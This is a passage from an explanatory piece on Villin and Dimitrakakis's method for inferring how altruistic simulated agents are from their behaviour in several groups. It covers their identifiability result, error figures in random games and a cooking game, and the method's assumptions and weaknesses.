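where r_i is what the agent wants for itself, the sum covers what the others want, and λ_i is its altruism. A selfish agent has λ = 0, and a negative value means that it prefers others to do badly.

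Observing only one group is often not enough to tell whether an agent cares about others or simply enjoys the act that helps them. Suppose a cook passes an onion to a colleague who values it at 4, and the cook's behaviour implies that passing it is worth 2. The cook may enjoy passing onions (*r* = 2, λ = 0) or may care about the colleague (*r* = 0, λ = 0.5). If the same cook places a value of 0 on passing an onion to somebody who has no use for it, only the second explanation fits. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved more generally that if each agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, an observer with full knowledge of their policies can recover every λ exactly.

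They then tested the idea on simulated agents, using an error scale on which random guessing scores 1. In random three-player games, their best method had an error of 0.024 when it observed several groups and 0.352 when it observed only one, from the same total amount of data. In a small cooking game with three mildly antisocial chefs, the error was 0.008 with several groups and 0.076 with one. When they built kitchen assistants from a rival method's inaccurate estimates, making the assistant more "altruistic" did not help the chef it worked with, and sometimes did harm.

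The method relies on the strong assumptions that agents know what the others want and that each is equally altruistic towards everyone, which rules out an agent that is kind to friends and spiteful to strangers. Villin and Dimitrakakis also tested it only in environments small enough to calculate without neural networks. Its main weakness for separating care from self-interested cooperation is that it assumes agents choose by the current state of the game alone. The model accounts for future returns that follow from that state, such as apples growing after someone cleans a river, but a tit-for-tat player responds to its partner's last move. Unless the state includes that move, the method could mistake a selfish agent's attempt to get its partner to reciprocate for altruism.
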